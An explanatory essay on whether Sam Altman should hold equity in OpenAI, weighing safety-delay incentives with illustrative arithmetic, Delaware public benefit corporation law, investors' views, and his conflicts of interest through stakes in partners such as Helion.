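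Altman himself made the case against equity in 2017, when he explained why OpenAI was a nonprofit: "We don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders."

The best reply is that the nonprofit could stop Altman if he tried to rush out a dangerous model to protect the value of his shares. Fortune (2026) reported that a special class of stock gives the nonprofit almost complete control over who sits on the company's board, and sole authority over "safety and security decisions". But the company's articles don't define those decisions, and the nonprofit's directors would have to be willing to use their power. Public Citizen pointed to November 2023, when the board fired Altman and pressure from the business side, including investors, got him reinstated.

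OpenAI (2025) replied to Musk in court that becoming a public benefit corporation would help it compete for capital and "top talent in service of the mission". That is a good reason to offer shares to investors and new staff, but a much weaker reason to give them to a chief executive who had already stayed for years without any.

### What would a safety delay cost him?

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that Altman owned 7% of OpenAI. Each $10 billion change in the company's value would then change his wealth by $700 million. Richmond (2026), in *Sam Altman's OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO, Eyes $850+ Billion Valuation*, put OpenAI's value at roughly $850 billion after its March funding round. At that valuation his stake, before dilution by later investors, would be worth:

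0.07 × $850 billion = $59.5 billion

Suppose Altman has to decide whether to hold back a new model for six months of safety testing, and the delay would lower OpenAI's valuation by 10%. The company would lose $85 billion in value, and he would lose $5.95 billion, which is more than his entire current fortune of about $4 billion, as estimated by Forbes. Without the stake, the delay would cost him almost nothing.

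Shares would also give him a reason to be careful, because accidents hurt shareholders too. Suppose releasing the model immediately might cause an accident that would halve OpenAI's value, a loss of $425 billion. A shareholder who cared only about money would accept the $85 billion cost of waiting if the chance of the accident were above 20% (85 ÷ 425).

But if the accident would also do $4 trillion of damage to everyone else, the total loss would be $4.425 trillion. Waiting would then be worthwhile for society once the chance of an accident was above about 2% (85 ÷ 4,425), ignoring what the public would lose by getting the model later. At a 10% chance, releasing the model would be better than waiting for the shareholder but worse for the public.

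The 20% threshold would be the same whether he owned 1% of OpenAI or 7%. A bigger stake matters because it makes money weigh more heavily against his other reasons for acting.

The example leaves out several things that could change his decision. After losing $5.95 billion he would still have more than $53 billion in OpenAI shares, and a man that rich may not care much about the loss. He might also be unable to sell for years. If his shares vested gradually and the price recovered after the delay, he would lose little or nothing, but if they vested only when OpenAI reached a target valuation, the delay might cost him far more.

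Concern for his reputation could make him rush or make him more cautious, since he might fear falling behind rivals or being blamed for a disaster. The board could tie his pay to something other than the share price, such as the results of outside safety audits. That would weaken the incentive to rush, but the directors would have to find a measure he couldn't easily influence.

### How Delaware law treats a director's shares

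OpenAI's business is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Section 365 of the state's corporation law (Delaware Code, *Public Benefit Corporations*) therefore requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors may consider other groups only where this helps stockholders financially, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains.

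Under section 365, a director's shares do not "alone" create a conflict of interest when the board weighs profit against the public's benefit, unless they would create one in an ordinary corporation. So Altman could own 7% and normally still vote on whether to give up profit for the public's benefit, even if the vote changed his wealth by billions. He would have a conflict if he stood to gain in a way that other shareholders didn't, for example in a vote on his own share grant. OpenAI's 2019 rules were stricter and would have barred him from both votes.

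The law also makes the board's decisions hard to challenge. Directors satisfy their duties if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not so bad that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. Members of the public can't sue over the balance. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can. If the company is listed, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At an $850 billion valuation, 2% of OpenAI is $17 billion. With a 7% stake, Altman could meet the threshold on his own.

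In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that directors of public benefit corporations don't have to seek the best price for stockholders when they sell the company, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds "Revlon Duties" Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026). OpenAI's directors could therefore accept a lower offer from a buyer who would better protect its mission. But a director with $59.5 billion in shares would lose a great deal of money by accepting it.

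In many situations, Delaware law allows but doesn't require directors to sacrifice profit. The more discretion they have, the more their personal motives matter, which is a reason to be wary of a large stake. On safety and security issues, however, OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require directors to consider only the mission.

### The investors' case for a stake

Investors usually want founders to own shares so that founders gain when the company does well and lose when it does badly. "Typically, you'd be concerned if the CEO didn't have aligned interest," Andy Harrison, head of the venture capital firm S32, told Goldman and colleagues in September 2024. Karthee Madasamy of MFV Partners, another venture firm, said it was unusual that Altman had no equity, not that he might get some. Madasamy thought a founder in his position would typically still own 7% or more, and noted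 that Mark Zuckerberg owned 28.2% of Facebook when it filed to go public.

In his Bloomberg newsletter, Matt Levine joked that the ideal career is one in which you are so rich that you offer to work for free, and your bosses insist on paying you at least $10 billion. "Nobody in history has ever been better at, like, business negging," he wrote of Altman, meaning that Altman made people more eager by putting them off. Levine thought Altman had done the same with OpenAI's product, by warning that it might destroy humanity while the company's valuation climbed to $150 billion.

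Levine was joking, but he took the investors' reasoning seriously. He had guessed that they wanted the grant more than Altman did, because the founder of a hot startup is supposed to own equity to align his incentives. What he jokingly predicted has not happened so far.

Investors argue for a stake that would align Altman with them, but OpenAI's nonprofit structure was supposed to put the mission ahead of investors' returns. Tracy Barba, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, told Goldman and colleagues that investors and company leaders may begin to put financial returns ahead of AI's long-term effects on society.

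There is little sign that Altman needed shares to work hard. OpenAI's valuation rose about sixtyfold between 2021 and 2026, and he had no direct equity throughout. He might have done even better with a stake, but it's hard to argue that investors suffered because he lacked motivation.

Altman's reported answer to investors also complicates the critics' case. A person familiar with the discussions said he had told investors not to invest if they didn't understand "the intrinsic motivation of getting to helpful AGI faster". If this is accurate, he already had a non-financial reason to dislike delays.

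### Altman's regret about refusing equity

In a Vanity Fair interview published in October 2026, Altman called his lack of equity a "big trust-destroying thing". Dina reports that he explained this by saying most people don't think about the world that way. Altman said money used to motivate him a lot and he still likes nice things, but there is no more "stuff" he wants. That was why he wished he had just taken the stock. He seems to mean that the money wouldn't have changed how he behaved, but owning shares would have made him easier to understand.

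The interviewer, Mark Guiducci, asked Altman whether he did the job for power. Altman said that "would be closer to true". He called the job the most interesting and impactful in the world, and said he wanted to leave a mark. The answer was fairly frank, although the setting was friendly, since Vanity Fair's owner has a content deal with OpenAI.

So Altman stood to gain from OpenAI's growth even without equity. People know how to discount what a founder with billions in shares says about his own company, but they may be less careful with someone who says he does the job because he loves it.

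However, a stake wouldn't make Altman want power any less, and it would give him a large financial motive as well. Fuller disclosure of his Y Combinator interest could also have prevented some of the distrust, even without an equity stake.

### His stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI

Altman has large financial interests in some of OpenAI's business partners. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reports that a document shown at the Musk trial listed his stakes in nine companies that had dealt with OpenAI, worth more than $2 billion in total at the end of 2025. The largest was $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion, followed by $633 million in the payments company Stripe. Altman testified that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and had vouched for the deal, but was "recused from it on both sides" when the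 companies signed an agreement in 2024. According to GeekWire, he said his recusal covered the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms, which leaves out the earlier stage when he brought the idea to the board. He also helped negotiate a data deal with Reddit while he owned a large stake in it, and said the board had asked him to because he knew the most about it.

In May 2026 the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked Altman for a briefing and for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC to scrutinise OpenAI's filings before it sold shares to the public. They wanted conflicts of interest and executives' transactions on the public record, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering*. Neither request was a finding that Altman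 had done anything wrong.

These investments may be the best argument for giving him equity, because someone who owns part of Helion and none of OpenAI gains if OpenAI pays Helion too much. But a 7% stake wouldn't remove that incentive. Altman owns about a third of Helion. If OpenAI overpaid Helion by $300 million, and all of that money added to Helion's value, his Helion stake would gain $100 million and his OpenAI stake would lose $21 million, so he would still be $79 million better off.

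Overpaying Helion would remain profitable for Altman unless his share of OpenAI were at least as large as his share of Helion. OpenAI equity would be a better safeguard in deals with a company such as the chip maker Cerebras, which has a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI. Altman's stake in Cerebras is worth only $3.2 million, so he would probably lose more from an overpayment as an OpenAI shareholder than he gained through Cerebras. With Helion, it would be better for the board to keep him out of the deal from the start or require him to sell his stake.

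### How have people with and without shares behaved?

Some OpenAI shareholders have acted against their own financial interests. Ilya Sutskever put his $4 billion of vested shares at risk when he joined the vote to fire Altman, although he changed sides within days. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, that "a large fraction" of his life savings was in OpenAI equity when he backed a court filing in support of the suit. These cases show that owning shares doesn't dictate what a person does, but they aren't good evidence of how most shareholders behave, because people who act against their financial interests are more likely to make the news.

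Altman's own conduct is mixed evidence. He went without equity for years while it became enormously valuable, which is hard to explain if he mainly wanted money. It is easier to explain if he was already rich and wanted control, or if he expected a grant later. But he kept large investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. His proposal that OpenAI invest in Helion "unnerved" some employees, according to press reports cited by the House Oversight Committee. Some reportedly avoided a Slack channel for discussing it because they worried their comments might end up in court. If the reports are right, his financial interests were already making it harder for staff to speak freely about a deal, even though he owned no OpenAI shares.

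His recent promises are harder to assess. In September 2026 he said that safety, rather than business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He told Vanity Fair that OpenAI was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could, and that the mission would come first after a listing. Asked what would happen if the shares fell because OpenAI missed profit targets, he said, "Then it falls." He can say that more easily than most chief executives because he would lose very little money. OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly yet, so he hasn't had to show how he would react to a fall in their price.
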